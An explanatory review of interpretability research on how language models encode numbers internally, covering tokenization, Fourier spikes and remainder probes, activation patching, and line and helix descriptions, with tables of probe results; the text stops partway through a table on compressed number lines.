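# Internal number representations in language models: Fourier features, helices and parallel pathways

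## How a language model holds a number, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a program that uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, and most of the models can add even though nobody programs the rules of arithmetic into them. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out how, using the values inside a trained network to identify the steps that lead from input to output. Arithmetic suits this research because every sum has one right answer and mathematics offers exact descriptions of what a model might store about a number, such as its size or its last digit.

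A language model can answer the prompt "36+59=" with 95 in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers to produce the next piece of text, with no written working. Most people would add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on one prompt. The graph showed the model estimating the answer's rough size while separately calculating its last digit, with no carrying. When asked how it got 95, however, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of its method, and researchers have to look at the internal values directly.

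### Tokens

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three openly available models and reported that each whole number has its own token from 0 to 361 in GPT-J, 0 to 557 in Pythia-6.9B, and 0 to 999 in Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, 36, 59 and their sum, 95, are single tokens. Gemma-2-9B reads numbers digit by digit, so to add 36 and 59 it must first combine the 3 and the 6 into 36.

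Older tokenizers were less consistent. Singh and Strouse (2024) showed in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3's tokenizer, which built its vocabulary by merging frequent strings of characters, could give 710 a token but not 711. Most newer tokenizers follow a fixed rule, which varies by developer. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models use single digits, while recent Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. Longer numbers have to be split. Tests in *IGC* (2025) showed that Llama 3.1 8B splits them from the left in groups of three, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45.

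That last convention makes addition less accurate. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers and changed the split by adding commas. Without commas, 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. With them, it becomes 8, 302 and 080 (plus the commas themselves), so thousands line up with thousands. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. When the answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added, the model was right only 8.25% of the time without commas. Its wrong answers almost always had the first three digits right and an error in the fourth, where the answer's second token begins. The number of carries, which makes a sum harder for people, had no visible effect. Singh and Strouse took these regular errors as a sign that the model follows some systematic procedure rather than loosely matching similar sums in its training data, but they could not identify the procedure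 from behaviour alone.

Kantamneni and Tegmark avoided the splitting problem by using only numbers from 0 to 99, so that each number and each answer took one token. Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0% of the 10,000 possible sums correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

Single-token numbers also make the inside of the model more interesting, because any order among the tokens comes from training. The token for 36 is an entry in a list, and nothing about the entry shows that the number ends in 6, that it is even, or that 37 comes next.

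### What the layers do

The model starts by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of values that it acquired in training. In GPT-J the list has 4,096 entries. A list of that length then runs through all the layers at each token position, and each layer adds its output to it. This running list is the residual stream, and its content at one layer and one position is an activation. In symbols, for one position and layer l:

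h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after the layer, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP adds.

An attention head copies information from one token position to another, but it can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. In "36+59=", the activation at the token 36 therefore can't contain information about 59, which comes later. The model can combine the two numbers only at 59 or later, and GPT-J mostly does so at the final token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the activation at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in its input, passes it through a fixed curve, and adds to the MLP's output in proportion to the result. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score,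 or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If 95 has the highest logit, it is the most probable answer.

A list of 4,096 values is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a weighted combination of the entries corresponds to a direction in that space. Researchers call a property of the input a feature if the model represents it in a recognisable way in its activations, often as position along one direction. For example, "is even" and "is around 40" could both be features of a number.

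### Remainders as positions on a clock

The remainder when n is divided by T is written n mod T. For example, 17 mod 10 is 7. n mod 10 is the last digit of n, n mod 100 is the last two digits, and n mod 2 is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones.

Suppose a clock has ten hours, numbered 0 to 9, and one hand that starts at 0 and moves forward one hour for each unit of a number. For 36, the hand goes round three times and stops at 6, where it also stops for 6, 16 and 26. The clock therefore shows a number's last digit but not its size. To add 59 to 36, the hand moves another 59 hours from 6 and stops at 5, the last digit of 95. A person adding 6 and 9 would get 15 and carry the 1, but the hand moves past 0 without carrying anything.

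Two values, cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10), are enough to store the position of a number n on a ten-hour clock. A model's activations contain a Fourier feature of period T if they have a pair of directions along which n traces a circle that repeats every T numbers. A first hint of such a feature is a Fourier spike, a peak at that period in the frequency spectrum of the number embeddings. Clocks with different periods would complement each other. On a 100-hour clock, 95 and 96 are less than four degrees apart, so a little noise could confuse them, but on a two-hour clock they are on opposite sides.

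### Reading a property, and showing that the model uses it

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property off the activations. In *Convergent Evolution*, for instance, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a probe to predict, from the embedding of n, the remainder when n is divided by T. Guessing among the T possible remainders would succeed about once in T tries. If the probe does much better than that on numbers absent from its training set, the embedding holds the remainder in a form that a simple formula can extract.

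A probe cannot establish that a model uses the information the probe finds. For example, a small model whose only task is to say whether a number is greater than 50 might start from number embeddings pretrained on general text, which happen to encode the last digit. A probe could then read the last digit from the model's activations with 99% accuracy. But erasing the last digit from the activations, while leaving the number's size intact, would not change any of the model's answers, because the model doesn't use that digit.

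The example is invented, but the effect is well documented. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the task used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe could still tell past from present in the network's activations. In the simplest network it scored 82.2%, compared with 82.4% when the same network was trained on ordinary data, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. These networks were older and much smaller than today's language models.

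Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap with numbers in seven language models of seven to eight billion parameters. They asked the models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² against 580. Probes on the models' activations picked the larger number in over 90% of cases, while the models' own answers were right in 50% to 70%. For Mistral-7B, the probe was 96.4% accurate, but the model's answers were right exactly 50% of the time because it nearly always named the second number. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they were trained on this task while the models were given a single worked example. Further training on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Yuchi and colleagues state that probing shows what a model represents, but not how the model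 uses it.

To show use, researchers have to intervene. The standard method is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three forward passes, and the running example fits the scheme easily:

1. Run "36+59=" and save the activation at the token 36, at some layer.
2. Run "21+59=", to which the answer is 80.
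3. Run "21+59=" again, but overwrite the activation at the token 21 with the saved one.

If the logit for 95 goes up, the saved activation carried information about 36 that later layers use. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured this rise and averaged it over 100 pairs of prompts. They also patched in a reconstruction of the activation, calculated from the number with a formula. If the reconstruction restores the answer nearly as well as the original activation does, the formula has captured most of what the model uses from that activation. This is a much stronger result than showing on a graph that the formula fits the activations well.

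Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that copying an activation from the run with the right answer into the other run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activation was necessary. If two heads each supply the last digit and either is enough, replacing one head's activation leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who ran only the necessity test on each head would wrongly dismiss both. The method also cannot find parts of the model that respond only to what the two prompts share. Swapping 36 for 21 cannot find the parts that recognise the plus sign, since both prompts have one.

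Ablation removes a component or direction to see what the model loses, and it needs no second prompt. Researchers set the activation to zero or, more cautiously, to its average over many inputs, since the activation may never be zero in normal operation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that other components sometimes compensate for the ablated one. In one case they cite, this made up for about 70% of what was lost, so the component looked less important than it was.

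Ablation can also be used to check a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct down into the features it read from. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Ablating features from this overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. This preprint covers one probe in one model, but it shows a milder form of the invented case, in which a probe can read mostly from features that have little to do with the output.

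Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about what a feature does. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) studied how six open models keep a running count. A small set of directions seemed to hold the count, because transplanting them transferred the answer and ablating them destroyed it. But the same directions also came to hold the number at nearly the same depth when the model merely copied it from the prompt. They turned out to carry whatever number the model was about to write.

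Steering goes one step further and changes a feature to produce a predicted answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature was also active in the middle of an academic citation, where the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers suppressed the feature and switched on the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. An intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce the predicted digit. The evidence was weaker in other experiments on the same model, where the researchers had to push features far above their normal values to get an effect. They took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

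All of these methods need access to a model's internal values, so outside researchers have worked mainly on small open models. They have also worked mainly on sums that the models usually get right, but many questions about numbers are harder. A model asked in a single forward pass whether 7,387 is prime can't do enough steps of trial division to find that the number is 83 × 89, so it has to guess. The last digit rules out 2 and 5 as factors, which makes "prime" somewhat more likely. Any reasoner can use this kind of clue under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that computation would settle. Do models also use their codes for addition when they make quick guesses about facts they have not computed?

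## Features that track a number's remainder

The last digit of 7,387 rules out 2 and 5 as factors. To rule out 3 or 7, a model guessing in a single pass would need the remainders on division by those numbers. Researchers have found these remainders represented in some models but not in others. They look for them in the frequency spectrum of the number embeddings and with probes, and the two methods can give different results.

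### The spectrum of the number embeddings

Suppose a model has N number tokens, 0 to N−1, and write e(n) for the embedding of n. The discrete Fourier transform of the embeddings is

F(ν) = (1/√N) × Σ e(n) × exp(−2πiνn)

The sum runs over all N numbers, and the frequency ν is one of 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., (N−1)/N. The term exp(−2πiνn) turns like a clock hand, by a fraction ν of a full circle each time n rises by 1. At ν = 1/10 it returns to its starting point every ten numbers. If some entries of the embedding also repeat every ten numbers, the products in the sum reinforce each other and the total is large. Otherwise, they point in all directions and mostly cancel.

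The power at ν, ‖F(ν)‖², is the sum of the squared totals over all the embedding's entries. A Fourier spike at period T is a peak in the power at ν = 1/T compared with the frequencies on either side. For example, if an embedding of the numbers 0 to 9 has a single entry, 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, its power is 2.5 at ν = 1/2 and zero at every other frequency except ν = 0, where the power depends only on the entry's average.

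Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that the number embeddings of many pretrained transformers have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues then found the same three spikes in every system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that build a list of values for each word from the words that appear near it. The spikes also appeared when they replaced each embedding with the number's frequency in the training text, because writers use round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than numbers such as 47 and 203, so frequency peaks at regular intervals.

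Models agree on far more than three periods. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, ranked the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Every pair of models had the same top 63 frequencies, whereas embeddings of randomly chosen tokens showed no such agreement. However, a few months earlier, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, had found little of the wave-like pattern in OLMo 2 32B, although that model got only 0.05% of sums of two numbers below 500 wrong. The two findings can both hold because a ranking shows which frequencies are strongest but not how far they stand out. A model evidently doesn't need a clean spectrum in its embeddings to add accurately.

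### Why a spike does not make a remainder readable

Fu and colleagues show that a spike at period 10 does not by itself show that the embeddings group numbers by their last digit. They test this separately with a linear probe, which predicts the remainder n mod T. The probe scores each possible remainder with a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, and picks the remainder with the highest score. If it succeeds, n mod T is linearly readable from the embedding.

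To compare the two claims, group the numbers into T classes by remainder and take the average embedding μ(r) of each class, along with the overall average μ. Let Φ(T) be the total power at 1/T and its multiples, 2/T, 3/T and so on up to (T−1)/T. When T divides N, the following identity holds:

Φ(T)/N = (1/T) × Σ ‖μ(r) − μ‖²

The spectrum therefore measures how far apart the class averages lie. It does not record how widely the members of each class scatter around their average, and a classifier needs to know both. Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts:

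- If Φ(T) = 0, no linear probe can classify n mod T better than chance.
- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ(T) > C for which no linear classifier is more than ε above the chance rate of 1/T.

Power at period T is thus not sufficient, and calling it necessary is slightly too strong. If 0, 2 and 4 lie on a line at −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2, both classes average 0, so Φ(2) = 0. Yet the rule "negative means even" gets four of the six right. Logistic regression, the type of probe Fu and colleagues mainly use, would still learn nothing here, because its best-fitting weights are all zero when the class averages coincide.

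The proof of the second part uses one-entry embeddings, e(n) = Ar + Bm, where r is the remainder n mod T and m is the number of whole times T goes into n. Suppose T = 5, A = 10 and B = 1, and n runs from 0 to 24. For 17, r = 2 and m = 3, so e(17) = 23. The numbers with remainder 2 (2, 7, 12, 17 and 22) have embeddings from 20 to 24, those with remainder 3 have embeddings from 30 to 34, and so on. Cuts at 7, 17, 27 and 37 therefore separate all 25 numbers by remainder.

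Raising B to 100 moves 17 to 320 and puts the numbers along the line in their ordinary order, so their remainders run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most five stretches, one for each remainder, and any long stretch holds all five remainders in nearly equal numbers. The best possible score is 9 out of 25, or 36%, compared with 20% for guessing. With N numbers, the best possible accuracy is 1/T + (T−1)/N, which approaches the guessing rate of 1/T as N grows. Φ(5) is still 5,000 for both values of B. Every class contains the same five values of m, so changing B shifts all the class averages by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

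The theorem concerns total power and does not guarantee a visible peak. In this small example, B = 100 adds so much power at neighbouring frequencies that no peak would be visible at 1/5. Fu and colleagues illustrate the construction with 1,000 numbers, T = 10, A = 5 and B = 31. The peak at 1/10 remains visible in their example, and the best linear accuracy falls to about 11%.

Better evidence that this happens in practice comes from a controlled comparison. Fu and colleagues trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, with the Llama 3 tokenizer and its 1,000 number tokens. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa:

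κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

As a percentage, κ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe, for any T. The transformer reached κ = 96 at T = 2 and 85 at T = 10, the latter corresponding to an accuracy of about 87%. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, reached 95 at T = 2 and 78 at T = 10. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary, stayed at chance for every T, as did the raw token frequencies.

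The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but within each class its embeddings varied far more in some directions than in others, and the periodic signal was hidden in the directions with the most variation. In the direction that best separates the classes, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them was about a hundredth of the transformer's. The LSTM had only about half as many parameters outside its embeddings (101 million against 189 million), but lack of capacity does not seem to explain the smaller ratio. Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four changed nothing. Adding residual connections, which give it a residual stream like a transformer's, raised κ to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10.

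### What training text contributes

Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered versions of the same data to find out which property of the text makes remainders readable. Some versions limited how much text the model could use at once, and others changed the numbers themselves. The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained in every version, but in some versions the last digit was no longer readable.

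| Training condition | What the model loses | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nothing | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers in view | Some contact between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers in view | Most contact between numbers | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | All but nearby context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | All but the closest context | 47.4 |
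| Only 1 number in view | All contact between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | All but one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | The link between a number and its text | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random by frequency | Everything except frequency | Chance |

The last row shows that number frequencies alone produce spikes, which explains why spikes are everywhere. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw frequencies. Readable remainders also require information about the context in which numbers appear, and the experiments point to more than one source. A model that never sees two numbers together still reaches 45.0, so the surrounding words must carry information about the last digit. This is plausible because prices often end in 9 and rough estimates in 0. A model trained on swapped numbers, which are moved out of their original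 text but kept in their natural sequence, reaches 28.8, so other numbers carry some information too. Word2vec, which learns embeddings from nearby words without intermediate layers, reaches 29.3 on the unaltered text.

The training procedure also matters, though less. The transformer reached 85.4 at T = 10 with the optimizer Muon, compared with 72.1 with the more common AdamW. (An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training.) Gated DeltaNet also did better with Muon, but Mamba-2, another non-transformer design, did slightly better with AdamW. Power and probe accuracy rose smoothly together throughout training.

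It is unclear whether readable remainders help a model calculate. Fu and colleagues took the ordinary transformer and the one whose numbers they had redrawn at random, and trained both further on six- and nine-digit addition. The ordinary one learned faster. But random redrawing destroys everything that text teaches about numbers, including their order and size, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage, if any, came from the remainders.

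### Why co-occurrence would produce circles

A theory published two months before Fu and colleagues' experiments explains how patterns of co-occurrence can turn into circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from word embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

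M(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur together and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. M is positive when the pair occurs together more often than chance. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that these models learn the strongest eigenvectors of the table M, which are the patterns that account for most of its variation.

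Suppose that M(i, j) depends only on the distance between i and j. For the months, this would mean that March and May go together as often, relative to chance, as October and December. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines, so the embedding of month x consists of pairs of the form

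√λ(k) × cos(2πkx/12), √λ(k) × sin(2πkx/12)

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where λ(k) is the strength of the kth wave in the co-occurrence pattern. The strongest pair, k = 1, puts the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues checked the predicted shapes against word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and against the internal activations of language models, and found close agreement for months. For years, which do not wrap round, the theory predicts an open, rippled curve, and they found that too.

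The circle also survived when the researchers deleted all the co-occurrences between one month and another, because words such as "ski" and "beach" are also associated with seasons and each month still co-occurs with them. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) generalises the argument to other symmetries, with the circle as the special case for concepts that repeat in a cycle.

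Applying the theory to the numbers 0 to 999 takes an extra assumption. In the months and years that Karkada and colleagues measured, co-occurrence fades smoothly with distance, roughly as exp(−distance/σ). The wave with wavenumber k then has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so slow waves are much stronger than quick ones. On a ring of 1,000 numbers whose co-occurrence faded in this way over half the ring, the wave that repeats every 10 numbers would have about a hundredth of the amplitude of the slowest wave. Its amplitude would also be almost the same as that of the waves on either side of it, so there would be no spike at period 10.

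A smooth decline in co-occurrence with distance therefore cannot fully explain how models represent numbers. Co-occurrence would have to rise again whenever two numbers differ by a multiple of 10, as it might in price lists, tables with regular steps and runs of round numbers. The general form of the theory allows for this because it makes no assumption about how co-occurrence varies with distance. This explanation would also fit the finding of Fu and colleagues that last digits become harder to read out as numbers share less context, although that experiment did not test the theory.

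### Addition as a source of remainders

Transformers can also learn these features without training on text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch only on addition problems. When the numbers had up to nine digits, probes could read the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly under both optimizers. When the numbers ranged from 0 to 999 and their sums were no greater than 999, the probes stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied between training runs.

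The difference comes from the tokens. The nine-digit model reads and writes numbers in groups of three digits. If the last groups of the two numbers are 730 and 512, their sum is 1,242, so the model has to write 242 and carry 1 into the next group. Each token of the answer is therefore a remainder on division by 1,000. These models use the same table of values to read tokens and to score possible answers, so training them to get remainders right directly shapes the embeddings. Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers fit exactly into 1,000. Sums that never pass 999 don't wrap round, so they don't favour any particular period. Fu and colleagues confirmed the role of the tokenizer with six-digit sums. Three-digit tokens produced the usual spikes and readable remainders, while a tokenizer that gave most six-digit numbers a single token produced neither.

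Training on sums in base 15 instead of base 10 made remainders mod 3, 5 and 15 perfectly readable, while training in base 16 made none readable. The proposed explanation is that 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5 split into factors with no common divisor above 1, so a model can find the last digit of a sum by solving two smaller problems and combining the answers. Since 16 = 2⁴ has no such split, the model gains little from learning the smaller remainders. The explanation fits all three bases, but only base 16 tests the case where no such split exists. If it is right, adding in base 10 gives a model no reason to learn remainders on division by 3 or 7.

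### Remainders on division by 3 and 7

Kadlčík and colleagues trained a probe built from sine waves to recover the exact value of numbers from 0 to 999 from their embeddings. It was almost always right for numbers absent from its training set, in most models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Because a number's value determines its remainders, the embeddings implicitly contain every remainder too. But a quick guess depends on whether the remainder is available in a form that the next layer can use without doing the division.

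In Fu and colleagues' own 300-million-parameter models, probes for remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, and even the mod 4 probe reached only κ = 34.9. Larger pretrained models gave different results. The table shows κ for the same kind of probe on their embeddings of single-token numbers.

| Model | Parameters | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 7 | T = 9 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −3.5 | 64.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
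| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 34.3 | 95.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | −10.4 | 77.6 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.4 | 96.8 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 73.7 | 98.8 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 48.5 | 84.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 99.8 | 82.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 98.8 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

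A probe can read n mod 3 almost perfectly in three of the eight models and partly in three more. Larger models do better within the Llama family, but size doesn't explain all the differences, since Mamba-2.8B far outperforms the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. A probe can read n mod 7 only in DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model, where it is right about 87% of the time (κ = 84.4). Since only one model is that large, it is unclear whether scale, training data or something else is responsible.

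For GPT-2 XL at T = 7, κ = −12.8 means an accuracy of about 3%, well below the 14% expected from guessing. The probe probably places an unseen number close to its neighbours, whose remainders mod 7 are always different from its own. This would be expected if the embedding records a number's approximate size but has no circular feature with period 7.

Theorem 1 does not apply to these cases, because neither 3 nor 7 divides 1,000. The frequency 1/3 also falls between two frequencies that the transform measures, 333/1000 and 334/1000, so a pattern of period 3 would spread its power over both. The evidence on 3 and 7 therefore comes from probes.

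An older study also found remainders modulo 3 easier to decode than remainders modulo 7. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They trained linear probes on the output of the first layer's MLP in Pythia-1.4B for numbers up to 500, with one probe for each modulus from 2 to 25. Nearly all the probes beat chance on unseen numbers, but the six worst were those for 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. They then tested the probes on items not written in digits, such as months, days and Roman numerals. Only the probes for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 15 and 20, which have no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5, were right more than half the time. The probe for 7 got every day of the week wrong, even though days repeat every seven.

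Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to place each digit of a number on a circle, in bases from 2 to 14 as well as 1,000 and 2,000. In base 10 the probes recovered all of a number's digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, including 3, accuracy was typically no higher than 20%. The low score in base 3 is compatible with the κ of 99.8 that Fu and colleagues found for Llama-3-8B at T = 3, because the probes had to get every digit right and only the last digit in base 3 is n mod 3. A number close to 2,000 has seven digits in base 3, so probes that got each digit right 80% of the time would get all seven right only 21% of the time.

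Number embeddings trained on integer sequences can encode divisibility by 3 much better than embeddings trained on ordinary English text. Ryskina and Knight (2021), in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, compared the two, training their sequence embeddings on the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a large database of sequences such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and tested them on 1,001 to 2,000. For divisibility by 3, always answering "no" gives 67% accuracy. The English embeddings scored between 47% and 67%, while FastText embeddings trained on the sequences scored 94% or 98%, depending on the version. For primality, where always answering "no" gives 87%, the English embeddings again did no better than that baseline, and the FastText sequence embeddings scored 100%.

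The primality result is less impressive than it sounds, because primes appear together in many of the database's sequences, and an embedding that reflects co-occurrence will group them without any test for factors. Still, the comparison shows that a simple method can learn these properties when they are prominent in the data. They might also be prominent in the mathematical text and code used to train large language models, though nobody has traced the remainders mod 3 in Llama or DeepSeek to a particular source.

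Levy and Geva have some evidence that Llama 3 8B uses its representations of decimal digits. They gave the model prompts such as "375+0=" and moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Substituting a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time. By contrast, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports that periodic and digit features accompanied the answer without controlling it in the open models that kept a running count, apart from the digit code in one Gemma model. This was true even though patterns of period 10 could be read from every one of these models by the last layer examined. Because a model may not use a feature that can be read from it, a remainder mod 3 would need the same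 kind of test before anyone could say that a model relies on it.

The results above for 3 and 7 cover only numbers that the models encode as a single token or that are below 2,000, but the numbers whose primality is hard to judge are often longer. Fu and colleagues extended their probes to numbers up to 999,999, which the models split into two or three tokens, and decoded the remainders from the last token's activation in a middle layer. In seven models, not including DeepSeek-V3, κ was at least 96 for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, but at most 2.7 for T = 7.

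Part of that contrast follows from the arithmetic. A number's last digit is always in its last token, so the model needs little computation to find the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10. For 7 it has to combine the tokens in a way that depends on how many digits the last one has. Llama 3 splits 7,387 into 738 and 7. Dividing 738 by 7 leaves 3, and the model would then have to multiply that 3 by 10, add the 7 to get 37, and take the remainder again, which is 2. Division by 3 is much easier, because 10, 100 and 1,000 all leave a remainder of 1, so the model could add the remainders of the parts. For 7,387 these are 0 and 1, so the whole number leaves 1. Llama-3-8B has both of those remainders in readable form in its embeddings, but whether it adds them is unknown, because the test on longer numbers covered 7 and not 3.

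## Numbers as lines, circles and helices

A model that stored only a number's last digit could not determine which of 17, 27 and 7,387 is largest, because all three leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. Researchers have proposed several descriptions of how activations encode both size and remainders. These descriptions differ mainly in which numbers are close together, which matters because activations are noisy and later layers are most likely to confuse a number with its nearest neighbours.

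| Description | How the activations hold n | Nearest to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Position along one direction, proportional to n | 16 and 18 |
| Logarithmic line | Position along one direction, proportional to log n | 18, then 16 |
| One circle per decimal digit | A separate angle for each digit | 7, 16, 18 and 27, all equally near |
| Sinusoidal code | Many waves, with no fixed periods | Depends on the waves |
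| Generalized helix | A line plus circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 7 and 27, if the circles are equally large and the line is weak |

### Size as a line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. These models read numbers one digit at a time, so the activation at the last digit is the earliest that can reflect the whole number. At each layer, a probe predicted the number from that activation:

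log₂(n) ≈ w · h + c

Here h is the activation, and w and c are the probe's learned weights and constant. Predicted and true values correlated strongly at every layer.

The word "linearly" in the title refers to the probe's weighted sum. The probe predicts log₂(n), which Zhu and colleagues chose because the numbers varied too widely for ordinary regression to be stable. On this scale, 10 is as far from 20 as one billion is from two billion. The researchers used the logarithm in every experiment, so their results support a line on which large numbers are packed together, but don't show whether an evenly spaced line would fit as well.

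The probes were also imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions fell within 1% of the true number. A 1% margin is far too wide for exact addition, since a prediction for 5,678 could be off by 50 and still count as correct. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions depended mostly on how many digits a number had. They followed the number's value closely by layer 10 and became noisy again by layer 30.

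To test whether the line affects answers, Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's activations at the final token along the probe's direction in layers 14 to 19. The model gave a larger answer than before in 73% of cases, far more often than with a control intervention. Any larger number counted as a success, so the test shows only that the direction influences the size of the answer.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model does not represent numbers along a line. They ran the model on 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at the 6 with the activation at the same position in 9999 + 1234. A probe can read the first two digits together at that position, so the transplanted activation held 99. If the model had used that value, it would have calculated 9978 + 1234 = 11212. It answered 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the transplant changed only the second digit.

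### A compressed line

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing between numbers in models' activations. They sampled numbers in clusters around powers of ten (the cluster around 100 runs from 81 to 120) and had each model copy them. They then reduced the activations to one dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA does not use the numbers' values, so it cannot impose an even spacing on them.

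AlQuabeh and colleagues summarised the spacing with an index β, which measures how fast the gaps between successive clusters grow. On an evenly spaced line, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so β = 10. On a logarithmic line the gaps are equal and β = 1. A value below 1 means even stronger compression. They also ran partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction most closely related to the numbers' actual values.

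| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
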